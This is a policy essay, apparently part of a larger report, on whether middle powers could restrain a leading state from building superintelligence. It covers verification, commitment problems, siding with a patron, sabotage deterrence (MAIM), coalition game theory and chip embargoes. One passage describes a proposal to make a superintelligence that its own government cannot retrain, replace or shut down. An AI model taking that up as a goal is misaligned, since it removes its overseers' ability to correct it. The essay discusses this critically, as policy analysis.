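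Scher lists 28 ways to check on research, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews and sting operations. These depend partly on how few people could contribute much to frontier AI, perhaps only tens of thousands. If AI systems take over the research, a secret project will need fewer people who might talk, and a government could copy the AI systems doing it at will. But Scher points out that monitoring AI systems closely would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

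For the near rival in the example, inspectors need only be slightly more likely than not to catch a secret project in time. That looks achievable if the project needs hundreds of thousands of chips, but doubtful if ten thousand are enough. Katzke and Futerman accept in a footnote that distributed training or much better algorithms would make control harder. Their reply to Vaynman and Volpe therefore weakens over the course of a halt as the technology improves.

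### The lead that a halt preserves

Even perfect inspections wouldn't remove the leader's existing advantage. The leader would enter a halt with better models and far more chips than anyone else, and it can't easily make a credible promise never to use them. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Everyone might gain if the leader could bind itself, but the others know it may later have good reason to change its mind.

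Coe and Vaynman trace their trade-off to a commitment problem too, because a state that inspects another can't credibly promise not to exploit what it sees. With AI, the leader's promise to keep to the agreement is doubtful even if it learns nothing from inspections. Aarne and Petrie note that an agreement based only on verification leaves each side with large amounts of computing power that it could immediately turn to forbidden work. At today's ratios, most of that computing power would be American. Other governments might know exactly how many chips the United States had and still be unable to stop it from restarting forbidden work.

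The usual deterrent to breaking an agreement is the threat that others will restart development too. That threat does little to deter a leader that expects to win the resumed race, and middle powers can't make it. They would have to rely on China's ability to race, or on economic and political penalties severe enough to change the leader's mind before it becomes dominant.

Locked chips might solve part of the problem. In one of Aarne and Petrie's designs, every member of a group of major states would have to approve any change to the chips' built-in rules. A leader that wanted to resume large training runs would then need the others' consent. Smaller states could share a veto, which would give middle powers leverage over the leader that they otherwise lack. But Aarne and Petrie expect major states to resist any system that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely. The leader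 would also have to accept the locks before it knew how the others would use their vetoes. And if it secretly found a way around the locks, everyone else's chips would still be locked.

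## The alternatives to joining

A government can fear dominance, prefer a halt over a race, and still have better options than joining a restraint agreement. It could side with the country it expects to win and hope for good treatment, threaten to sabotage that country's AI projects, or try to build competitive AI itself. A state might do any of these and also join, so how much these options weaken the case for an agreement depends largely on what the state must give up to join.

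### Siding with the leader

Researchers who model the geopolitics of superintelligence call siding with a superpower the "Vassal's Wager". A middle power supports the superpower in the race to build superintelligence and hopes to share in its victory. Even if superintelligence stays under human control, the wager succeeds only if the superpower builds it before its rival does and avoids a ruinous war on the way. The superpower must also respect the middle power's sovereignty after it no longer needs allies, because the middle power would have no recourse if it didn't.

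In the earlier example, a middle power rated an ally's victory at 80, a halt at 60 and any other country's victory at 0. It expected 57 from the race if its ally had a 70 percent chance of winning. That figure assumed that the race stayed peaceful and the ally kept its promises. If there is a 10 percent chance of a war that leaves the middle power with 0, and the ally is only 80 percent likely to keep its promises, the expected value of the race falls to about 41.

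A single middle power, though, can only choose between siding with the leader and joining a coalition that might obtain a halt. If the leader abandons any ally that joins, and the coalition then fails, the middle power can expect only about 1. The table shows how likely the coalition must be to succeed for joining to be the better choice.

| Chance that the leader keeps its promises | Value of siding with it | Chance of success the coalition needs |
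|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 51 | 85% |
| **80%** | 41 | 68% |
| **40%** | 21 | 34% |

The figures in the last column are high for a coalition that would have to stop both the United States and China. But if the leader would still treat the state as an ally, the state loses nothing by joining. It keeps its 41 if the coalition fails and gets 60 if it succeeds. The wager is an alternative to an agreement only if the leader makes its allies choose between them.

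Chatham House, a British think tank, calls aligning with a superpower a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to provide access to its AI. It thinks this can be the most rational choice for a state with serious security threats, little technical capacity or strong existing ties to one side. Its best example is the United Arab Emirates, which used its capital, energy and location to become the first international partner in the American data center project Stargate. In return, it got access to advanced models. Most governments have less to offer. Chatham House also warns that an aligned state has few options if its patron's priorities change, and loses access to the rival bloc's technology and markets.

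A middle power can also choose the wrong patron. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Leicht imagines the United States restricting its best models while China sells slightly weaker ones cheaply. A state that takes the Chinese offer saves money, but its security may later depend on the American models it gave up. If both superpowers restrict their models, Leicht thinks a middle power will need a patron, and will have to be hard to replace and good at keeping secrets.

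Some governments try to avoid choosing between the superpowers. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments, cooperate with each superpower on selected matters and offer to act as go-betweens on rules for AI. They can do this because both superpowers want their cooperation. A dominant superpower would no longer have to compete for it, so hedging offers little protection against dominance, the outcome these states have most reason to fear.

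### How secure is access?

The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for everyone shows how quickly other countries can lose access to American AI. The Commerce Department told the company to get a license before giving any foreign person anywhere access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to a law firm's summary, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said the restriction covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The order made no exception for allies such as Britain, and it applied even to foreigners on Anthropic's own staff.

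Anthropic couldn't limit the cutoff to foreigners because it had no way to check users' nationality in real time, Brookings reported in *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The department authorized release to specific trusted partners and then withdrew the controls on June 30. The standoff lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

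A short order against one company is limited evidence. Foreign customers could use other companies' models in the meantime, and there is no sign that Washington wanted to put pressure on its allies. But being an ally didn't protect anyone's access. The order also hurt American users, which gave the government a reason to lift it quickly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to evaluate whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality. With such controls, a future order could apply to foreigners alone, and the government might then have less reason to lift it quickly.

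Losing access for 18 days is a nuisance at today's pace of AI research. If research were going ten times faster, a state would miss the equivalent of six months' progress in that time.

### Building a national alternative

A government that doesn't trust foreign suppliers could try to develop its own frontier AI, but hardly any state can afford to. The Brookings Institution reports that five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it for AI. The European Union hopes to raise about €30 billion for up to seven large computing centers. South Korea has done well for its size, but its models aren't as good as the leaders' best. By its own ministry's count, it produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

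National projects also tend to depend on foreign parts. Noetra, a Japanese consortium building AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which exposes it to American export controls. Brookings recommends that middle powers pool their efforts in areas where they are already strong, such as industrial AI for hospitals, power grids and railways. They would aim to have enough alternatives that no single supplier could dictate terms to them.

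National AI could make dependence safer for a middle power without making it a contender. In the race model, raising its chance of winning from 1 to 3 percent would add only 2 points to its expected payoff, compared with 59 from a halt. National AI is therefore a poor substitute for an agreement, though it might help a state survive if the leader cut it off for joining one.

### Keeping leverage over the leader

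Forethought has a plan for middle powers that accept they can't win the AI race, mainly democracies such as the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. These countries would help the United States against China, but use American dependence on that help as leverage to protect themselves. The plan has two stages, and either could be enough if it worked.

In the first stage, middle powers try to stay economically and militarily strong while AI improves rapidly. Above all, they need access to the best models on the same commercial terms as American companies, and their armed forces need comparable access. They could host data centers for American AI companies in return for guaranteed access, buy large stakes in those companies, and use so much of their AI that cutting off foreign customers would be expensive.

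Forethought hopes that access to AI might be enough to keep these countries prosperous. AI needs factories, skilled people, physical labor and established businesses to produce much, and most of these are outside the United States. If several AI companies also compete on price, their customers could get a good part of the gains. This argument would fail if superintelligence could quickly build its own factories and robots, as the people who most fear dominance expect.

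The plan also needs a penalty for an American government that withholds access, so middle powers would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Forethought admits that this is far outside what governments now consider acceptable, but argues that middle powers have no other credible alternative to depending on American goodwill.

A middle power that expects good treatment from Washington and bad treatment from Beijing would hurt itself by carrying out this threat to switch to China. A country that Washington has already cut off has less to lose by switching, so its threat is more believable. It would still need to trust China, whose promises would be just as hard to enforce after a Chinese victory. The threat must also be made while the United States still depends on foreign equipment. Brookings opposes any such use of supplies, arguing that it would invite the confrontation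 that middle powers want to avoid.

The same threat could help bring about a halt. In the earlier example, the leader refused a halt because it had a 70 percent chance of winning and needed only 60. If losing its suppliers would cut that chance to 55 percent, it would prefer a halt. The threat would be risky for middle powers, though, because the leader might not believe them, and carrying it out would bring the near rival closer to winning.

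Forethought's second stage is for middle powers that see the United States heading for total dominance anyway. Forethought says they should first demand a pause or slowdown. It thinks the United States might refuse, since a pause would mean giving up a lot if there is little risk from misaligned AI. We are considering that situation here, so a refusal is likely. The middle powers would then demand that American superintelligence be unable to help anyone crush them. If the United States accepted, it could still become enormously rich, and it would get economic cooperation and fewer threats against its data centers.

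This safeguard is hard to make permanent, because the United States would have to be unable to retrain the AI, replace it or destroy the computers it runs on. In effect it would hand military and political power to an AI forever, which Forethought concedes might seem insane to Americans. Inspectors would need to know both how the company trained the model and whether the AI could defeat everyone trying to override it. Forethought thinks a gradual transfer of control is more realistic, and advises middle powers to ask early, because their leverage shrinks as the American lead grows.

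### When the leader's promises are credible

A promise is easier to believe when keeping it is in the leader's interest. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, argues that rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well, and when both sides have little to gain by backing out. A deal that trades chips for access to AI meets these conditions as long as the leader needs the chips. Once superintelligence can design and build replacements, the leader can cut off access.

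Once a state is dominant, it should be more likely to keep its promises of wealth to other countries than its promises of sovereignty, because it could still profit from trade with them. Respecting a country's sovereignty means tolerating its government even when that government obstructs something the dominant state wants. Trade does not guarantee this, since the dominant state could let the country grow rich while deciding who runs it.

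The leader's promise is also more credible if the other state can punish the leader for breaking it. James Fearon argues in the same collection that a nuclear power can respond to coercion on important enough matters by raising the risk of nuclear war. The United Kingdom might therefore trust an American promise not to conquer it, if the British nuclear arsenal remained secure and independent enough. But it couldn't credibly threaten to use nuclear weapons to enforce a promise of access to AI.

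Forethought suggests "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centers if the United States withdrew access to its AI. These would protect allies even after the United States no longer needed their chips, but only if the switches still worked against a superintelligence and the allies dared to use them. A country leading in AI that would accept this much foreign control might also consider a restraint agreement.

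### Buying states out one at a time

Even a leader that nobody fully trusts can offer something now, such as chips, weapons or access to its current models. It could break up a coalition with small offers if it approached each member separately.

Suppose ten middle powers press for a halt, perhaps through a treaty among themselves of the kind some researchers have proposed. Each adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success, so together they have a 50% chance. If each country values a halt at 60 and a race at 1, its expected value as a member of the full coalition is 30.5.

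A state that leaves lowers the chance of a halt by 5 points, which is a loss to it of only about 3. Whatever the others do, it does better to leave if the leader offers it anything worth more than that. If the leader offers each of the ten states something worth 4 and all of them accept, each ends up with 5 instead of 30.5. Together they have given up a chance of a halt worth 295 to them in exchange for favors worth 40.

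The leader would have to offer more to a state that is hard to replace. If the Netherlands, home to the chip-machine maker ASML, added 30 points to the chance of a halt, the leader would have to offer it about 18. That may still be a small amount for a country that expects to dominate the world.

The leader could use threats as well. Brookings expects that Washington might respond to even a modest joint effort on industrial AI by attaching conditions to chip licenses, tightening cloud contracts or using its security relationships to discourage countries from taking part. A coalition that tried to stop American superintelligence would presumably meet stronger resistance.

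Some evidence suggests that the United States is thinking along these lines, though about a different kind of group. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, about Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. In the letter, the department would tell 35 governments that they can't combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The apparent target is China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Kazakhstan has joined both groups. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send the letter. The wording is broad enough to cover groups unconnected to China, and a restraint coalition would almost certainly conflict with American expectations.

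### Threatening the leader's projects

Fear of dominance might restrain the leading country without any treaty. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states would sabotage any rival project that seemed about to give one country control of the world. A government that expected sabotage would hold back from an open bid for dominance. They called this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked.

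Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence only to a limited extent, because nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. A state therefore doesn't need to show that it could strike back after an attack, and the threat can deter even if the state whose project is stopped might never find out who was responsible. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

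The original argument relies on the fear that a rival will control superintelligence and the fear that the rival will fail to control it. Only the first is relevant here. It still gives China or Russia a motive to interfere with an American project, but a close American ally that expects to benefit from the project's success has much less reason to want anyone to sabotage it.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and estimates a probability for each. The first, mentioned earlier, is a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if an American superintelligence were built. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If it did, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25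 percent. The first estimate partly reflects the danger of an American superintelligence escaping control, so the total should be somewhat lower if that danger is excluded.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, doubt that the threat is credible. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticized the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr has since repeated their main objections. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI depends on huge, visible data centers, fragile supply chains and companies with poor security, and that protecting all of them would take much time and effort.

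Both sides have a point, because the attacks that a state could most easily carry out are likely to achieve the least. A government might get away with minor interference, but the leading state could probably repair the damage and continue. An attack large enough to stop an American project would be hard to hide and could start a major war. For MAIM to work, either an intermediate attack must be able to cause a long delay without provoking massive retaliation, or the threat must work mainly through fear of escalation.

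RAND's researchers also point out that a country that stops its project loses about as much as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well keep going and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still be useful if it slowed the race, made the leader spend money on defenses or steered the leader away from the most dangerous methods. This is a reasonable defense of sabotage, but a weaker claim than saying the threat of it would make a country stop.

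### Seeing the danger in time

A state that plans to stop a rival just before it becomes dominant has to know how close the rival is. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that rivals can't see each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Mazarr agrees, and adds that no obvious threshold would justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a red line, meaning a limit that would provoke a response if a state crossed it. The leading state would cross it by letting a large fleet of AI systems develop the next generation with no human involvement. Another critic, David Abecassis, objects that superintelligence could follow within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years in most projections, and that inspections could make earlier limits possible if necessary.

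Delaney points out that automation of AI research is a matter of degree, and that the United States could also expand its computing power and its largest training runs in steps, each too small to justify an attack. But he and the defenders of MAIM argue that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that nobody has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

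A vague threat works best when the leader can easily stay well away from whatever might trigger it. A company can sell AI, build data centers and improve its models without intending to dominate anyone, but these activities may still look dangerous to Beijing. The leader can't avoid everything that might alarm a rival without giving up much of its ordinary AI industry.

Mazarr doubts there will be a decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, earlier in some fields than in others, and to take years to change the balance of power. This would make a well-timed attack harder, but it would also give a rival less reason to attack, because other countries would have time to adapt. If he is right, MAIM fails partly because the fear behind it is exaggerated.

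He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep up in AI and make their societies harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient. MAIM's supporters want states to avoid drastic steps to protect their projects, because a project that nobody can stop frightens rivals. Resilience might prevent a war, but it would also take away one of the few ways a frightened rival can put pressure on the leader.

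### A reason to bargain and a route to war

To see when an attack would make sense, suppose it has a 50% chance of forcing both sides to accept a halt worth 60 to each. If it fails, the race continues, and the leader expects 70 and the near rival 25. Either way, the attack has some chance of starting a war, which is worth −100 to both.

If defeat is worth 0 to the near rival, it should attack only when the chance of war is below about 12 percent. If defeat is worth −100, the race is worth −50 to it, and it should attack even if the chance of war is as high as 52 percent. Fear of dominance makes the threat more credible because the rival will accept a much greater risk of war. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), President John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between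 one in three and even. In this example, a government that greatly feared defeat would attack at those odds.

The leader has good reason to bargain with such a rival. If an attack carries a 20 percent chance of war, the leader can expect 32 from a race in which the rival is certain to attack and 60 from a halt. Without the risk of war, it would expect 65 from the race and carry on, as the RAND researchers predict. So most of the deterrent effect comes from the danger of escalation.

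Both sides would prefer halting the race to this attack, but the attack could still happen because the leader may not know how much its rival fears defeat. If the leader thinks the chance of an attack is only 20 percent, its expected payoff from racing is 62, so it continues. It would choose a halt only if it thought the chance was above about 26 percent. A rival that really does rate defeat at −100 would attack a leader that keeps racing, leaving both sides much worse off than if they had negotiated. The leader may also want to stop but be unable to prove that it has.

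Mueller cites Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 as an example of a desperate state starting a disastrous war, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly if they faced a decisive defeat in AI. Threatening to destroy China's AI industry in return might not deter them, since a country losing the race has less to lose from such an exchange. Mazarr and his colleagues fear that if both sides were constantly looking for signs of danger, a misreading could start a war. Pre-emptive strikes also make the rivalry worse in Root's model.

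*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms. If the leading country's government believes this, it has less reason to stop its AI development. The paper also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. If a country waits too long to threaten the leading country, the leading country may therefore attack first.

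The threat of force can lead to an agreement. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for American limits, and that this would make it easier for Washington to agree. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals wouldn't trust a voluntary halt unless they could detect violations and stop them, so states that join an agreement would also need to be able to sabotage a violator's project.

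### Who could make the threat

Very few states could openly attack AI facilities in the United States. Mueller thinks others might manage smaller attacks that are harder to trace, but these would probably have limited effects. China could do more than most, but if it expects to copy American advances and put them to better use, an attack would slow the work it hopes to benefit from. Its intelligence services would then be more interested in stealing American research than in sabotaging it.

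Russia has less to lose from disrupting the race because it has little chance of winning. Delaney thinks this may give it more reason than China to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country in Russia's position might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Russia's nuclear weapons would make it dangerous to retaliate against, but they might also convince it that it could survive without risking an attack.

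Most middle powers can't credibly threaten force. A US ally such as the United Kingdom would also wreck the relationship it relies on for its security if it made such a threat. Some middle powers could instead threaten to withhold supplies, and others can only hope that a stronger country restrains the leader in AI.

Middle powers that rely on China's threats to restrain the United States might not like the result. Delaney describes a successful version of MAIM in which the two countries slow down together and eventually build superintelligence while monitoring each other. That would relieve China's fear of American dominance, but a country such as India could end up facing two superintelligent powers instead of one. A middle power that wants nobody to build superintelligence would need a place in the negotiations, and it can't get one by waiting for China to make threats on its behalf.

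## Coalitions of many states and who pays for them

Every state that fears the leader would be tempted to free ride on a campaign to stop it, because the states that took part would lose trade with the leader, spend money on sanctions and face its retaliation. Premise 5 fails if every government leaves the campaign to others.

Suppose ten middle powers would each lose 50 units if the leader became dominant. Each state that puts pressure on the leader loses 3 units by doing so and lowers the risk of dominance by 4 percentage points. That reduction is worth 2 units to the state (4% of 50), so it loses 1 unit on balance, and none of the ten contributes. Yet each contribution is worth 20 units to the ten together, and if all of them contributed, each would be 17 units better off.

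### How large a coalition can hold

Economists call a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The economist Okada traces the idea to 1980s research on cartels. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) found that treaties achieve little when many countries share a natural resource, because no higher authority can enforce what they sign.

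*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) presents a later model in which members do whatever is best for them as a group, each outsider does what is best for itself, and every country is free to stay out. The table applies these rules to the ten middle powers.

| States contributing | Net gain to each contributor | Gain to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | −1 | 2 |
| **2** | 1 | 4 |
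| **3** | 3 | 6 |
| **10** | 17 | n/a |

A coalition of three is unstable because a member that leaves gets 4 instead of 3 while the other two keep contributing. A coalition of two is stable because if either member left, the other would stop contributing and both would get nothing. So the only stable coalition has two members, and it lowers the risk of dominance by 8 points, when all ten states could have lowered it by 40.

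All ten states would stay in the coalition if contributing cost each of them 19 instead of 3. Nine states would lose by acting without the tenth, so none could leave and expect the rest to continue. But even with all ten contributing, each would gain only 1. Barrett finds that, in general, a treaty can keep nearly every country in the world only when the total gain from cooperating is small.

Economists have since found exceptions to Barrett's result. Eichner and Pethig note in *Self-enforcing environmental agreements and international trade* that the basic model allows at most three signatories, but they find considerably larger stable coalitions when the countries trade with each other. Others have shown that a large coalition can hold even when there is much to gain, depending on how costs and benefits change as more countries act. Barrett's result therefore describes what tends to happen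 and may not apply to every treaty.

Extreme fear would also solve the problem. If each state expected to lose more than 75 from dominance, a contribution would be worth more than 3 to the state that made it, and all ten would contribute without a treaty. This works only for states that can noticeably lower the risk. A small country that could lower it by half a point would contribute only if it expected to lose more than 600.

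### When every member is needed

Sanctions may have no effect until enough states join, since the leader either stops or carries on. In the earlier example, the leader expected 70 from a race and 60 from a halt. If each middle power's sanctions reduced the value of the race by 2, five states would bring it down to 60, leaving the leader indifferent. A sixth would bring it down to 58, and the leader would do better to stop.

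Suppose that six of ten states acting together would cut the risk of dominance by 40 points, while fewer than six would achieve nothing. Each of the six gains 20 and gives up 3. A member that left would keep the 3 but lose the 20, so all six stay. The other four gain 20 without giving anything up and have no reason to join, so the coalition is stable.

Nobody acting is also an equilibrium, because a state that imposes sanctions alone loses 3 and gains nothing. A state should act only if it sees more than a 15 percent chance that exactly five others will do the same. A treaty can remove the risk of acting with too few others by binding nobody until six states have signed. But it doesn't determine which six, and each state would rather be one of the four that stay out and get 20 than one of the six that sign and get 17.

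Governments wouldn't know how much pressure the leader could withstand, either. If stopping it might take three states or nine, each additional member makes success only a little more likely, and staying out becomes tempting again. The number of states needed also rises as the leader gets closer to winning. With a 90 percent chance of victory, the leader would expect a payoff of 90 from the race, and stopping it would take sixteen states.

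The leader could break up a coalition of six quite cheaply. It could pay four of the ten states a little to stay out, since each of them expects to be protected anyway if the other six act. The coalition would then need all six remaining states, so the leader would have to pay only one of them, slightly more than 17, to stay out too. Spare potential members protect the coalition if a state drops out by accident, but they offer little protection against a leader that is paying states to stay out.

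### Making outsiders pay

Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Barrett points out that the treaty restricts trade with countries that don't join, while the Kyoto Protocol on climate change has no such penalty.

William Nordhaus developed this idea for climate clubs in 2015. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations, a tariff of a few percent was enough to get almost every region to join when the carbon price was low. When the price was high, even larger tariffs were not enough, because countries saved too much money by staying out.

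In the example where each contribution lowers the risk by 4 points, a state gains 1 by not contributing, so a penalty of more than 1 on outsiders would be enough to make it join. If each member's trade restrictions lower an outsider's payoff by 0.25, three members can impose a penalty of only 0.75, which is too little to make outsiders join. Five members can impose 1.25, and then every remaining outsider does better by joining. Once all ten states are members, the restrictions no longer apply to anyone, so they do no harm.

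A club can instead reward its members with access to AI or computing power that it denies to outsiders. It can't use the safety that a halt brings as a reward, because no state can be excluded from that. Access might be a strong inducement, since *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and Clare, 2025) warns that many countries may not get the benefits of advanced AI by default. But a club has to keep providing rewards after everyone has joined, and a club of middle powers would have much less AI to offer than the leader does.

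Barrett argues that the main difficulty is persuading countries to join, and that getting them to comply then takes almost no extra effort. The worst a member can do by cheating is to behave as if it had never joined, so a penalty that deters it from leaving also deters it from cheating. This seems right for a state whose only duty is to impose sanctions, but it is wrong for the leader and the near rival, which could gain far more from a secret advance than from openly staying out.

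Penalties that work on middle powers may also be far too weak to work on the country leading in AI. A climate club would mostly use tariffs to get modest contributions from countries with only modest reasons to refuse. A restraint coalition would have to make one of the world's largest economies give up what it may regard as the most valuable technology in history, and that country could retaliate.

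### A treaty for middle powers

The researchers who coined the term "Vassal's Wager" have drafted a treaty that middle powers could start without either superpower. It would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. Members would then stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. A country that continued dangerous AI research outside an agreed system of inspections would face growing penalties, from targeted sanctions to embargoes and eventually complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and use force in self-defense.

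No state would have to go first, and outsiders would be worse off for staying out. Members would agree in advance on which penalties each action would bring, impose them together, and share the losses from any retaliation. The hope is that as the coalition grows, each superpower will realize that it could badly weaken the other by joining. If one joined, the other would face economic isolation and have a strong reason to follow.

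Together, the European Union and India would just about meet both thresholds. The EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Canada and Australia would not, because they produce about 30 percent of the world's output but have only about 9 percent of its people, so they would need at least one or two very populous partners. The thresholds measure a coalition's size, not its power over AI, so the EU and India could bring the treaty into force without Taiwan or South Korea, whose factories the leader needs. If the treaty took effect before the coalition was strong enough to influence the leader, its members would get very little for what they paid.

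Members might not impose the harshest penalties. Barrett considers a threat credible only if the countries making it would still want to carry it out when the time came. Cutting off all trade with the United States would do enormous damage to the members themselves, so they would be tempted to settle for a milder penalty. Recent experience isn't encouraging. Bruegel (2025), a European think tank, complains that free-trading nations failed to stand together against President Trump's tariffs, where much less was at stake. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has since called for democratic middle powers to work together as the world order breaks down. Emerson (2026), in *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity*, notes that Carney's speech won wide applause. However, the speech didn't propose limits on AI, and the applause didn't commit any country to act.

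In an online discussion of the treaty, one critic argued that a superpower that thought superintelligence was two to five years away would accept huge economic losses to get it. The drafters agreed that this was reasonable and said it was why they had included the right to use force. They also hoped that economic penalties would slow the superpowers down and give middle powers time to build a stronger military deterrent. That could happen, but relying on a military deterrent makes the plan much more dangerous, and governments that thought they were joining a trade agreement might leave when asked to prepare for war.

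The same critic said that the United States could press members one at a time and make it attractive to leave early. The drafters admitted that their first version didn't deal with this, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. They thought the coalition would ultimately need leaders who were deeply afraid of superintelligence. They argued that it would be hard to tempt leaders who believed that, even in the best outcome, the United States would dismantle their state.

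This reply doesn't depend on anyone losing control of AI, so in principle fear of dominance could sustain the treaty by itself. But few American allies are likely to be afraid enough for that. In the earlier example, a middle power that rated its ally's victory at 80 expected 57 from the race and 60 from a halt. It would gain only 3 from a successful coalition, and Washington could easily offer more than that or threaten to take more away.

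Another commenter suggested that middle powers might prefer to acquire weapons of mass destruction, especially if they feared losing their sovereignty more than extinction. The weapons could be cheaper than a national AI industry, and joining a coalition also means giving up some sovereignty. A state that builds its own deterrent doesn't have to rely on nine others to pay their share. Weapons would be useless against an AI that had escaped everyone's control, so this alternative is most attractive in the case considered here, where states mainly fear being dominated by another state. However, weapons would deter invasion much better than they would deter economic pressure, and each new arsenal would make other states less safe.

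Nobody seems to have published a formal model of a coalition of middle powers trying to stop a leader from building superintelligence. In Barrett's model, the countries are all alike, none of them tries to break up the treaty, and there is no deadline. A useful model would need members of very different importance, a leader that could bribe and punish them, and a date after which their pressure no longer mattered. Without such a model, the calculations above show what could go wrong but not how likely it is.

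### What the chip suppliers could do

A few countries have far more influence over AI than their size suggests, because they make things that the leader can't easily replace.

| Input | Main suppliers | How soon the leader would feel a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Finished AI chips** | TSMC in Taiwan, mostly to American designs | Within months |
| **High-bandwidth memory** | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | Within months, though Micron could supply some |
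| **The most advanced chip-printing machines** | ASML in the Netherlands | Probably years, since installed machines would keep working for a while |

European, Japanese and South Korean companies also supply optics, measuring equipment, wafers and other materials, according to Brookings. If the leader needs every one of these inputs, free riding is less of a problem, because each supplier can see that its own decision matters.

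An embargo would stop the flow of new chips but leave the leader with the chips it already had. How much time this would gain depends on how fast the leader could progress without more chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a finding that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of given ability by a factor of three each year. If the leader's chip stock would otherwise grow fourfold a year, as computing power does in Gan's example, its effective computing power would grow 12-fold a year without an embargo and threefold with one. Under an embargo, a year's progress would then take about 2.3 years, and a leader two years from superintelligence would need about four and a half.

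That is probably an upper limit, because the leader could stockpile chips beforehand and expand its own factories, and the United States already has some. An embargo would also slow progress less if it came late. If AI had already made research on algorithms ten times faster, the same embargo would stretch one year of progress to less than 14 months. The suppliers would therefore have to act while superintelligence still seemed fairly distant, when their governments would find it hardest to justify the cost.

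The suppliers are also mostly American allies. Taiwan relies on the United States to deter a Chinese attack, and South Korea relies on it for protection against North Korea. An embargo on America alone would help China catch up, which Taiwan wants to avoid. The United States could also retaliate through the same supply chain. Brookings notes that American export rules already cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. These governments have the most power to stop the United States, but they have less reason than most to fear its victory and more to lose by opposing it.

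Other states could pay the suppliers to join an embargo. Suppose an embargo by three suppliers has a 20 percent chance of producing a halt, and each supplier would lose 10 units from missed sales and American retaliation. If each supplier, as an American ally, would gain only 3 from a halt, its expected gain from the embargo is 0.6, so it refuses. Ten middle powers that are not American allies would each gain 59 from a halt, or about 12 from a 20 percent chance of one. They could cover the suppliers' net losses for less than 3 each. But each of the ten would prefer that the other nine pay, and no payment could replace American protection for Taiwan.

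A coalition that could work together this closely might instead decide to build advanced AI itself. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could pool their computing power and talent to develop competitive frontier models. Governments that joined mainly to avoid dependence on the United States might prefer that to a halt, particularly if it brought their own companies business.

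### Starting with Washington and Beijing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper from the American Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have the United States and China lead the coalition. At first, they would be the only members of its governing council. They would offer other states security and access to computing for permitted uses, and could impose sanctions on states that refused to join. No middle power would have to confront the leader in AI, and the two largest economies would bear much of the cost.

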